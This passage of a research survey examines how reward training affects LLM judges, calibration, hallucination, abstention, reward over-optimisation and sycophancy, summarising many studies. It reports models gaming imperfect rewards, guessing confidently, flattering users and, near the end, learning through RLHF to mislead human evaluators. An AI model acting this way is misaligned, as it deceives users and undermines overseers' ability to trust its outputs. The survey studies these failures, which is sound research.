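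Reward can also teach a judge to look for evidence. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to write code, run it and use the output before they decide. If a program fails when run, the judge has a reason for its verdict that doesn't depend on how the program looks. When comparing two answers, these judges scored up to 7.7% higher than judges that reason only in words. One version learned without demonstrations.

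### Predicting which research will be influential

Citations eventually give some indication of how the scientific community judges a research idea, whose value can't be checked against an answer key. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and used GRPO to train models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair was cited more. They counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the same paper when they swapped the order.

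A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. Some of the gains for smaller models are less impressive than they look. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but random guessing would score 25% under the two-order rule, so the untrained model was mostly failing to answer consistently.

Tong and colleagues then tested whether the skill carried over:

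| Test of the 30-billion-parameter model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics papers, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Improvements of 8 to 12 points also remained when the two papers shared an author or covered similar topics. The result for reviewers is the most interesting, because reviewers score a paper before it has collected most of its citations. The model has therefore learned something that predicts both review scores and citations. That could be quality, or it could be the fashionable methods and bold claims that both reviewers and later readers like. The model is given only abstracts, so it can't assess whether the experiments were any good.

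The study shows that a model can learn to predict scientific opinion from citation records, which may be enough for some uses. It doesn't show that reward was needed, because it has no judge trained by SFT on the same pairs.

The researchers also used a smaller version of the judge as a reward model to train a 30-billion-parameter model to propose follow-up research. The trained model's ideas beat those of the same model before training 81.5% of the time. When an untrained judge supplied the reward, the figure was 73.0%, so training the judge accounts for only a modest part of the improvement. Three other language models decided which ideas were better, and nobody carried the ideas out.

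### Learning to mark arguments from expert ratings

In philosophy and AI safety strategy, even citations aren't a trusted measure of quality. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post from August 2026, describes an attempt to teach a model to assess arguments in such fields. The researchers had a collection of critiques of arguments, each rated by a human expert. They trained Qwen 3.6-27B to read a critique and rate it with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning.

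The training aimed to improve judgment but used no reward. It used a supervised loss that raised the probability of digits close to the expert's rating, much as pretraining raises the probability of the writer's next word. Any improvement in judgment is therefore evidence of what imitation can do.

The researchers measured error as how far the model's ranking of the critiques differed from the expert's. Across five splits of the data, training closed about half the gap in error between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data and to 0.053 after twelve. That last result required only 262 rated critiques. So few examples can't have taught the model much philosophy, and the researchers believe the examples mainly brought out an ability the model already had.

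Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. In one test set, the original model gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless, and to 10% of the equally poor ones written by people. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. The original model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good argument. The gap between 29% and 10% could also come partly from how the researchers selected the model-written critiques. They filtered them with other judge models, and poor critiques that judges tend to overrate are more likely to pass such a filter.

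To see whether the trained model was just reacting to style, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the model kept its advantage. On Mandarin translations, the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five splits after three passes, but its error fell to 0.055 on the split with longer training. The model can't simply have memorised phrases. The researchers acknowledge that it might still rely on some feature that survives rewording, such as whether a critique names a specific premise. They want to use judges like this one as reward models next, and they expect models trained against these judges to find and exploit such weaknesses.

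### The right verdict from different cues

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six chat models to rate 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable. They compared the results with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess sites against published criteria. The models identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did less well on the reliable ones, and two of the models rated about a third of those unreliable. Even where the models agreed with NewsGuard, this may not show judgment if they did so for the wrong reasons.

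Loru and colleagues argue that the models were not really evaluating the sites. Their best evidence is that the models did almost as well with only a site's web address as with the text of its homepage. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address and 0.86 with the text. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than other reliable sites, perhaps because similar political language is common on unreliable sites.

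They then had 50 volunteers and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash assess Italian news sites using the same procedure. Both usually ranked factual accuracy as the top criterion. After that, the model ranked ownership disclosure highly, while the volunteers gave more weight to emotional language and professional writing.

Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, draws a stronger conclusion in the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. "Where a human judges, a model correlates," he writes, comparing a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. He thinks a model can't represent truth at all, and so can't do what judgment is for.

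The difference in cues doesn't support this conclusion. The volunteers' ratings had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, whereas the model's preferred cue, ownership, is one that NewsGuard uses. If relying on different cues from ordinary readers disqualified a judge, it would disqualify NewsGuard's staff too. Experts often use different cues from one another and can still judge well. For example, one doctor may diagnose pneumonia from a chest X-ray and another by listening to the lungs.

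The results for web addresses are a better argument, but for a narrower claim. An outlet's reputation is a sensible reason to trust or distrust it, and people use it too. But relying on reputation is different from assessing what is on the page, and it is useless for a site too new to have one. The errors about right-leaning sites are more serious, because there the models seem to follow a cue even when it leads to the wrong answer.

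These results don't show how reward training changes the cues a model relies on, because Loru and colleagues tested only finished chat models. In principle, rewarding correct verdicts makes a model rely more on cues that predict the label and less on those that don't. *JudgeLRM* found that reward training made judges more consistent when the two answers swapped places and reduced their preference for whichever came first. An answer's position is unrelated to its quality, so relying on it lowers the reward. But if the longer answer is the better one in 80% of training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer earns an average reward of 0.8. Careful reading that is right 85% of the time earns only 0.05 more, so the judge may never learn it. Supervised training on the same labels would have the same problem.

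### Predicting a verdict and having grounds for it

A judge trained to match labels may learn to assess the work itself, or it may only learn to predict the raters, as a bookmaker can predict which novel will win a prize without reading any of them. Agreement with the labels can't distinguish the two while the labels are right. Researchers could instead test the judge on questions that the raters get wrong, such as what the capital of Australia is, because only a judge that is predicting the raters will share their mistake.

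Citations are a natural way to run this test. Tong and colleagues note that some important papers attract little attention at first. A judge trained only on citations from the first two years could be tested on old papers that readers ignored for a decade and then cited heavily. If it rated these papers above others that were equally obscure at first, it would have learned more than early popularity. The papers would have to be missing from its pretraining text, because otherwise its ratings might come from memorized information about their later success.

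Another approach is to change only the work being judged. The method de Oliveira and colleagues used to damage medical answers would suit this well. A researcher could put one serious error into a copy of a good paper and a harmless change of similar size into another copy. A judge that bases its rating on the work should mark down only the first copy and be able to say where the error is. For news sites, a researcher could put an unreliable site's articles under a respected site's name and see whether the rating depends on the name or the articles.

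A judge's stated reasons also need testing, because a reward for the verdict alone doesn't depend on them. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* points out that even when people have explained their preference, the standard reward doesn't use the explanation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures whether a judge's critique is consistent with its verdict, separately from whether the verdict is correct. Consistency doesn't show that the critique influenced the verdict, since a model can choose first and then write a matching critique. A stricter experiment would edit the critique before the judge reaches its verdict, for example by replacing "the proof assumes what it sets out to show" with praise for the proof, and check whether the verdict changes.

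Researchers would learn the most about reward by running these tests on three judges made from the same base model: one given only instructions and examples in its prompt, one fine-tuned on reasoned judgments, and one rewarded for correct verdicts on the same pairs. If reward mainly makes a judge better at predicting labels, the rewarded judge should lead on ordinary pairs and lose that lead on pairs where the labels don't match the quality of the work.

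## Whether reward training teaches models when they do not know

A model might grade other people's answers well and still not know how far to trust its own. In 2023, the idea that reward training teaches a model to recognise when it is unsure became a leading argument for the method. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk that the news site The Decoder summarised, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg set it out in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). Both wanted to explain *hallucination*, in which a model states a plausible falsehood as fact.

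### The case that imitation teaches guessing

Suppose a fine-tuning example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and an expert has supplied the answer, "Solo". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to say what it knows. If it didn't, the same example teaches it to give an answer it has no basis for. The expert can't prevent this because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

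Goldberg acknowledged that the model may just memorise the answer, which does no harm. But developers want fine-tuning to carry over to new questions, and a model that generalises from an example like this learns to answer even when it does not know the answer. A model rewarded for its own answers should do better, because made-up answers are usually wrong and score badly. Goldberg concluded that developers have to use reinforcement learning for questions of fact. Schulman saw a role for both methods, with demonstrations teaching a model how to express doubt and reward teaching it when to do so.

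The argument depends on the assumptions that teaching a model facts it doesn't know encourages it to guess, that trainers can't find out what the model knows, and that a wrong answer earns less reward than "I don't know".

### What new facts do to a model

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the first assumption in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They asked the model about each fact with ten different prompts, collected 17 answers per prompt, and classed the fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

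The damage depended on the length of training. When training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when the model did best on held-out questions, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all. A copy trained only on unknown facts then correctly answered 55.8% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right, down from 95.6% at the early stopping point.

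This harm differs somewhat from the one Schulman described, since the model started making mistakes about facts it used to know. It may also have a different cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. A model could have this problem without having learned to guess.

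*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports the original argument more directly. When models faced unfamiliar questions, their wrong answers resembled the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. But this also means that imitation can teach abstention, because if developers change those responses to "I don't know", the model learns to say that instead. Sampling a model's answers, as Gekhman and colleagues did, is a workable way to find which examples to change. Goldberg was therefore wrong that only reinforcement learning would work, although this method borrows from reinforcement learning, since developers must collect the model's own answers and check them against a key.

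Teaching a model to abstain at the right moments is harder. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that can consult retrieved documents, including a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned for abstention. Fine-tuning raised the model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model also declined more than half of the answerable questions. The original model had answered 43.2% of those questions correctly, not far below its 49.1% on all answerable questions. Fine-tuning had mostly taught the model to decline more often, and little about which questions to decline. Goldberg had worried that both imitation and reward might produce too many "I don't know" answers.

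### How the scoring rule decides the outcome

Most RLVR gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 on average and an honest admission earns nothing, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and guessing pays only above 50% confidence. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. These are the average scores for answering, where "I don't know" always scores 0:

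| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Suppose a model asked for somebody's birthday gives the right date 10% of the time, a wrong date 60% of the time and "I don't know" the other 30%. If a right date scores 1 and the other answers score 0, the mean reward is 0.1. Wrong dates and "I don't know" are both 0.1 below the mean, so training discourages them equally. If a wrong date scores −1 instead, the mean is −0.5. Wrong dates are then 0.5 below the mean and "I don't know" is 0.5 above it, so training makes "I don't know" more likely.

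Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive makes hallucination persist after pretraining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who want to rank high on leaderboards have a reason to produce models that guess. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust its caution accordingly.

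They also explain why base models hallucinate before any reward is involved. Writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one, because a model's probabilities can serve as a test of truth. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate of this test) − V/E − δ

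where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that ordinary pretraining pushes towards zero. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so V/E is tiny. Nothing in a text lets a model work out the birthday of someone it has barely read about, so the test often fails and the model must often write falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the corpus contains no mistakes. A model that answered only from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would no longer be a good predictor of text.

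Human raters don't apply a fixed penalty. Schulman pointed out that OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings, which record that one answer is better than another but not by how much. He also noted that raters approve of what sounds right. Training on rankings therefore rewards a model much less for admitting ignorance than Goldberg's argument requires. One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the supervised models hallucinated less than those trained with RLHF. Another replied that this held only for the largest model.

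### Confidence before and after reward

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contained the best-known evidence that reward damages calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the probability that the base model gave to an answer closely matched how often that answer was right. After reinforcement learning, the match was much worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts and attribute the base model's good calibration to its training loss. The logarithmic loss penalizes a model for giving too much or too little probability to what comes next, so pretraining directly encourages calibration.

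This partly reverses the argument of 2023, because the purely imitative stage produced the better-calibrated model. However, pretraining calibrates a model to what people write. If 60% of writers call Sydney the capital of Australia, a base model that is well calibrated to their writing will give "Sydney" a probability of 60%, even though the capital is Canberra.

Reward training also changes what a model's probabilities mean. The training is meant to raise the probability of the right answer, for example from 30% to 90%, and the 90% then reflects how often the answer was rewarded as well as how good the evidence for it is. A trained model might still be able to state its confidence in words, so researchers need to study those statements too.

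OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly known answers (results reproduced in Simon Willison, 2025). o3 hallucinated on 33%, about twice the 16% of its predecessor o1, but it also gave more right answers, 59% against 47%. If these figures are all shares of the full question set, o3 attempted about 92% of the questions and o1 about 63%. With one point for each right answer and no penalty for errors, o3 would score higher, 0.59 to 0.47 per question. If each wrong answer lost a point, o1 would score higher, 0.31 to 0.26. OpenAI had trained both models with reward, so the comparison shows that one reward-trained model guessed more than another, but it does not isolate the effect of reward.

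*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of reward. It uses more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as one asking how much medicine to give a dog without stating the dog's weight, to measure how often models decline to give a definite answer. One set of tests used Tülu 3, an open family of models with a published checkpoint after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and then DPO generally made the model abstain more often where it should. RLVR, which trained it on mathematics and on following checkable instructions, then made it abstain less. Questions with missing context were an exception, because abstention on those had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

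Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were made from. Developers had fine-tuned both on written reasoning, so in this case the models picked up the fault through imitation. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning, so they seem to have detected the problem, but they then gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. Model size made almost no difference in these tests, although *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain better.

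Newer models make fewer factual errors. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives an incorrect-claim rate of 0.8% on prompts resembling real conversations, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5. AI Tools Verified (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. These rates aren't comparable with PersonQA results, because OpenAI chose PersonQA's questions to provoke hallucinations. They also don't measure calibration, because a model can make fewer mistakes and still express the same confidence in those that remain.

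*Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) reported that the models in its study hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was therefore some indication that an answer was wrong, but a poor one, since 40.2% of the unhedged answers were also wrong. When models answered questions that lacked essential context, they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context only 5.7% of the time.

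### Rewarding "I don't know"

If the scoring rule is to blame, changing it should help. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition mathematics with the usual reward, and every model became less willing to decline unanswerable questions. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that lacked a necessary fact or were impossible for some other reason, and gave the reward on those only for "I don't know". These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model:

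| Test | Ordinary reward | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, declined | 1% | 81% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, declined | 1% | 94% |
| Unanswerable competition problems, declined | 1% | 73% |
| School word problems, correct | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500, correct | 70% | 70% |
| 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, correct | 55% | 47% |

The model improved on factual questions even though it had practised declining only in mathematics. But all the answerable tests were technical, so the results don't show whether it also began to decline factual questions it could have answered. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned almost nothing from the same training and declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. It had declined almost none of them after ordinary training, and reward can't reinforce an answer that a model never gives.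 Goldberg foresaw this problem and suggested using demonstrations first.

*TruthRL* (2026) rewards correct answers, penalises false ones and treats "I don't know" as acceptable. This reduced wrong answers on several sets of questions. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to avoid errors in long answers by including less information, and the researchers had to adjust the reward to stop this.

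### Rewarding stated confidence

"I don't know" is a crude way to express doubt. A doctor who is 70% sure of a diagnosis should be able to say so. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting their true belief. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

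p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the expected reward for a given answer is highest when the model reports its actual chance of being right. The remaining p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also favors the model's best answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01 if the model reports 10% confidence, and −0.63 if it reports 90%.

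Not every proper scoring rule works here. If the Brier score were the whole reward, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding c fixes this, because the deliberate error earns 0 and an honest attempt earns p² on average. If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, the deliberate error would still earn 0, but an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

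Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model would often have grounds for doubt. They then tested it on six other kinds of question, including mathematics and science. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy:

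| Training | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, calibration error | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary reward training, the calibration error in both settings equalled the share of wrong answers, exactly as it would for a model that always reported complete certainty. The trained model's calibration on HotpotQA improved only because it was right more often. Elsewhere, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse. Rewarding well-calibrated confidence removed most of the error with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before answering helped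 far less, and left its calibration error on HotpotQA at 0.34.

Damani and colleagues trained the separate confidence model by supervised learning on the first model's answers, each labelled right or wrong. It achieved most of the improvement, and on mathematics it was better than the confidence-rewarded model at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement therefore seems to depend on information about which of the model's *own* answers were right, which supervised learning and reward training can both use. Reward training has the practical advantage that the confidence estimates keep up as the model improves.

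The rewarded model was still far from reliable. It had a large error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks, and it sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

### Forecasting, where events supply the score

The same rule can score predictions about the future. The reward for a forecast q is −(q − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is a clear example of what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward. Nobody knew the answer when the question was written, so a model can't earn the reward just by learning what an expert would approve of.

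Calibration alone doesn't make a good forecaster. The Brier score, which penalizes inaccurate forecasts, rewards both honesty and the ability to tell cases apart. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Their average penalty is 0.21. Someone who can sort the days into one half with a 50% chance of rain and another with a 10% chance is equally well calibrated, but their average penalty is 0.17.

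However, the outcomes of events are a noisy training signal. An event that a forecaster rightly gives a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, and the reward then favours a forecast of 30%. Even over a hundred such forecasts, chance typically moves the observed frequency four or five percentage points away from 70%. A model that imitated an excellent forecaster's probabilities would avoid this noise, but would also copy the forecaster's mistakes. Another problem with training on past events is that the model may have read about the outcomes during pretraining.

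An August 2026 essay, *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, considers forecasting the easiest kind of open-ended judgment to repair after reward training. If a model's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, a simple program can replace 90% with 70%. The essay mentions a system that uses such corrections and is supposedly as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the correction can't distinguish between events to which the model gives the same probability. If a model gave the same wrong chance of rain every day, the program could change it to the average, such as 30%, but couldn't identify which days were more likely to be wet. The system's accuracy also doesn't show what reward training contributed to it. Damani and colleagues tested only questions with existing answers, so their results don't show whether a model that learns calibration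 on those would also be calibrated about the future.

### Whether an earlier checkpoint would be better at philosophy

The essay's main hypothesis is that heavy RLVR damages a model's ability to do philosophy and other conceptual work, so an earlier checkpoint might do it better than the finished model. It attributes the damage partly to a habit of guessing, along with a loss of variety and worse writing. It distinguishes confident wrong answers to questions that have answers from settled-sounding answers to questions that don't, such as "Which moral theory is correct?" A question with a false premise, such as "Why did Gödel prove that arithmetic is inconsistent?", tests whether a model will challenge the premise.

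The essay says that nobody seems to have measured the second habit. AbstentionBench partly measures it, since it includes questions with unknown answers, false premises and subjective answers. Tülu abstained less after RLVR, which fits the hypothesis. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that questions with unknown answers were the one type that leading models handled well. Their benchmark also gives credit for any suitable expression of uncertainty, including "I don't know". A philosopher asked about moral theories would give a better answer than that, saying which considerations favour each theory and what would change their mind.

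The essay itself gives good reasons not to use an early checkpoint. Conceptual research also involves following a long argument and checking its steps, and reward training improves both. Training may also suppress good habits without removing them, so prompting could bring some of them back. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more. An early checkpoint may also already reflect RLVR, because developers often fine-tune on reasoning written by reward-trained models.

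If the habit comes from the scoring rule, as Song and colleagues' results suggest, developers could change the rule and keep the later training. To test this, researchers could compare a model before RLVR with two copies of it, one trained with the ordinary reward and the other with unanswerable problems mixed in. If the copy trained with unanswerable problems were best at philosophy, using the early checkpoint would be the wrong remedy. That copy might not be best, because a model can check a mathematics problem for a missing number, whereas a contested question usually comes with plausible arguments for several answers.

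The essay suggests that trained philosophers grade the reasoning, using each model's best attempt out of many so that a less reliable checkpoint isn't penalised for its failures. The graders would also need an up-to-date list of open questions.

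## What models learn when the reward misjudges quality

A model trained on a score that gives no credit for "I don't know" learns to guess. More generally, whenever a score differs from the quality it is supposed to measure, a model can learn what scores well instead of what makes an answer good. Further training can widen the difference, because it favours the highest-scoring answers, and a growing share of those are answers that the scorer overrates.

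### How the score and the quality separate

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised a language model against each one. The smaller reward model's score kept rising during optimisation, while the larger reward model's score rose, peaked and then fell.

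One way of optimising was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The true gain fitted a simple curve:

gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and the gain is gone by d = 4. Halving b doubles the height of the peak. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets.

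Ordinary random errors wouldn't make quality fall. If the reward model's score were true quality plus normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, quality would keep rising, half as fast as the score. For quality to fall, the reward model must badly overrate some answers, like the garbled summary about gymnastics, and optimisation must lead the model to produce them.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons brought almost no improvement. A 6-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimise more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. DPO and similar methods also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve used for reinforcement learning to these methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's verdicts. It found that correcting for answer length did not eliminate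 the problem.

Collecting more preferences helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that, in a simplified setting, the best possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(K, log M))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. When comparisons are the limit, raising the ceiling by about 40% means squaring their number, for example from a thousand to a million. Allowing K to grow much beyond log M adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, the peak gain followed the predicted pattern closely. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well.

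### Why preferences can favour agreement

More data can't remove a bias that the raters have. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing human preference data, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

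*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when such a bias makes a model more sycophantic. The best policy under a KL penalty weights answers by an exponential of their reward, so agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of that exponential is higher for answers that agree with the belief than for answers that correct it. A few very high rewards can dominate this average.

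Suppose a user believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, and the model agrees 30% of the time. Every correction earns a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0, but one in ten is especially charming and earns 2. Corrections then earn more on average, 0.5 against 0.2. These are the results for different weights of the KL penalty:

| Weight of the penalty (β) | Share of answers that agree |
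|---|---|
| No training | 30% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 95% |

So a reward model that prefers the truth on average can still produce a sycophant if training pushes hard enough.

To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Whether optimisation makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on the reward.

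In the best-known public case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that post-training had given too much weight to short-term signs of what users liked.

### Sycophancy before reward training

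Some researchers dispute that reward is the main cause, arguing that models are already sycophantic before reward training and that this training adds little. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early evidence, which is mixed. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large base models agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023 Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models, and more of it after instruction tuning. But when the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's models, the base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

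Open models with published checkpoints allow a closer look. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three of them after each stage of training. These are some of their results, where higher numbers mean more sycophancy:

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
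| Gives up a correct answer | Olmo 3 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Gives up a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

A third test measured how often models validated users or avoided direct guidance when giving advice. Scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after SFT, and preference training changed them by at most four points. Across all nine comparisons, preference training increased sycophancy in only four, by 4.2 points on average.

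This is good evidence against blaming preference training alone, but it doesn't rule out reward as a cause. Olmo 3's largest increase in agreement with opinions, about 12 points, came during its final RLVR stage. Much of the SFT data came from stronger models that had already been through preference training, so imitation may have passed on sycophancy that reward first produced. In all three families' preference data, the preferred answers activated the model's internal direction for sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones, so the data did favour agreement, even if the models had little left to learn from it.

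Yao and colleagues suggest that the studies can be reconciled because "sycophancy" covers two behaviours. They measured a model's *lead*, which is the log of the ratio of the probability it gives its own answer to the probability it gives the user's suggestion, and then how much the suggestion reduced that lead. If a model gives Canberra 80% and Sydney 10%, its lead is log 8, or about 2.1. If a user suggests Sydney and this reduces the lead by 1.5, Canberra stays ahead. A model that gives them 50% and 25% has a lead of only 0.7, so the same reduction changes its answer. Counting changed answers would make the first model look more independent, although it was only more certain of its answer to begin with.

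Every base model tested already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Post-training mostly kept this ranking and made models much firmer in their answers. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the post-trained versions dropped them more often at every level of certainty. This tendency to give way was already present after SFT. DPO then weakened it in Tülu 3, whereas each later stage strengthened it in Olmo 2.

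Yang and colleagues' base models did give up correct answers, perhaps because the simulated users later supplied arguments and citations, which a base model may treat as evidence. Yao and colleagues read only one answer letter, mostly from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

A sycophantic model agrees with a user's mistaken beliefs. Reward can also teach a model to defend its own mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

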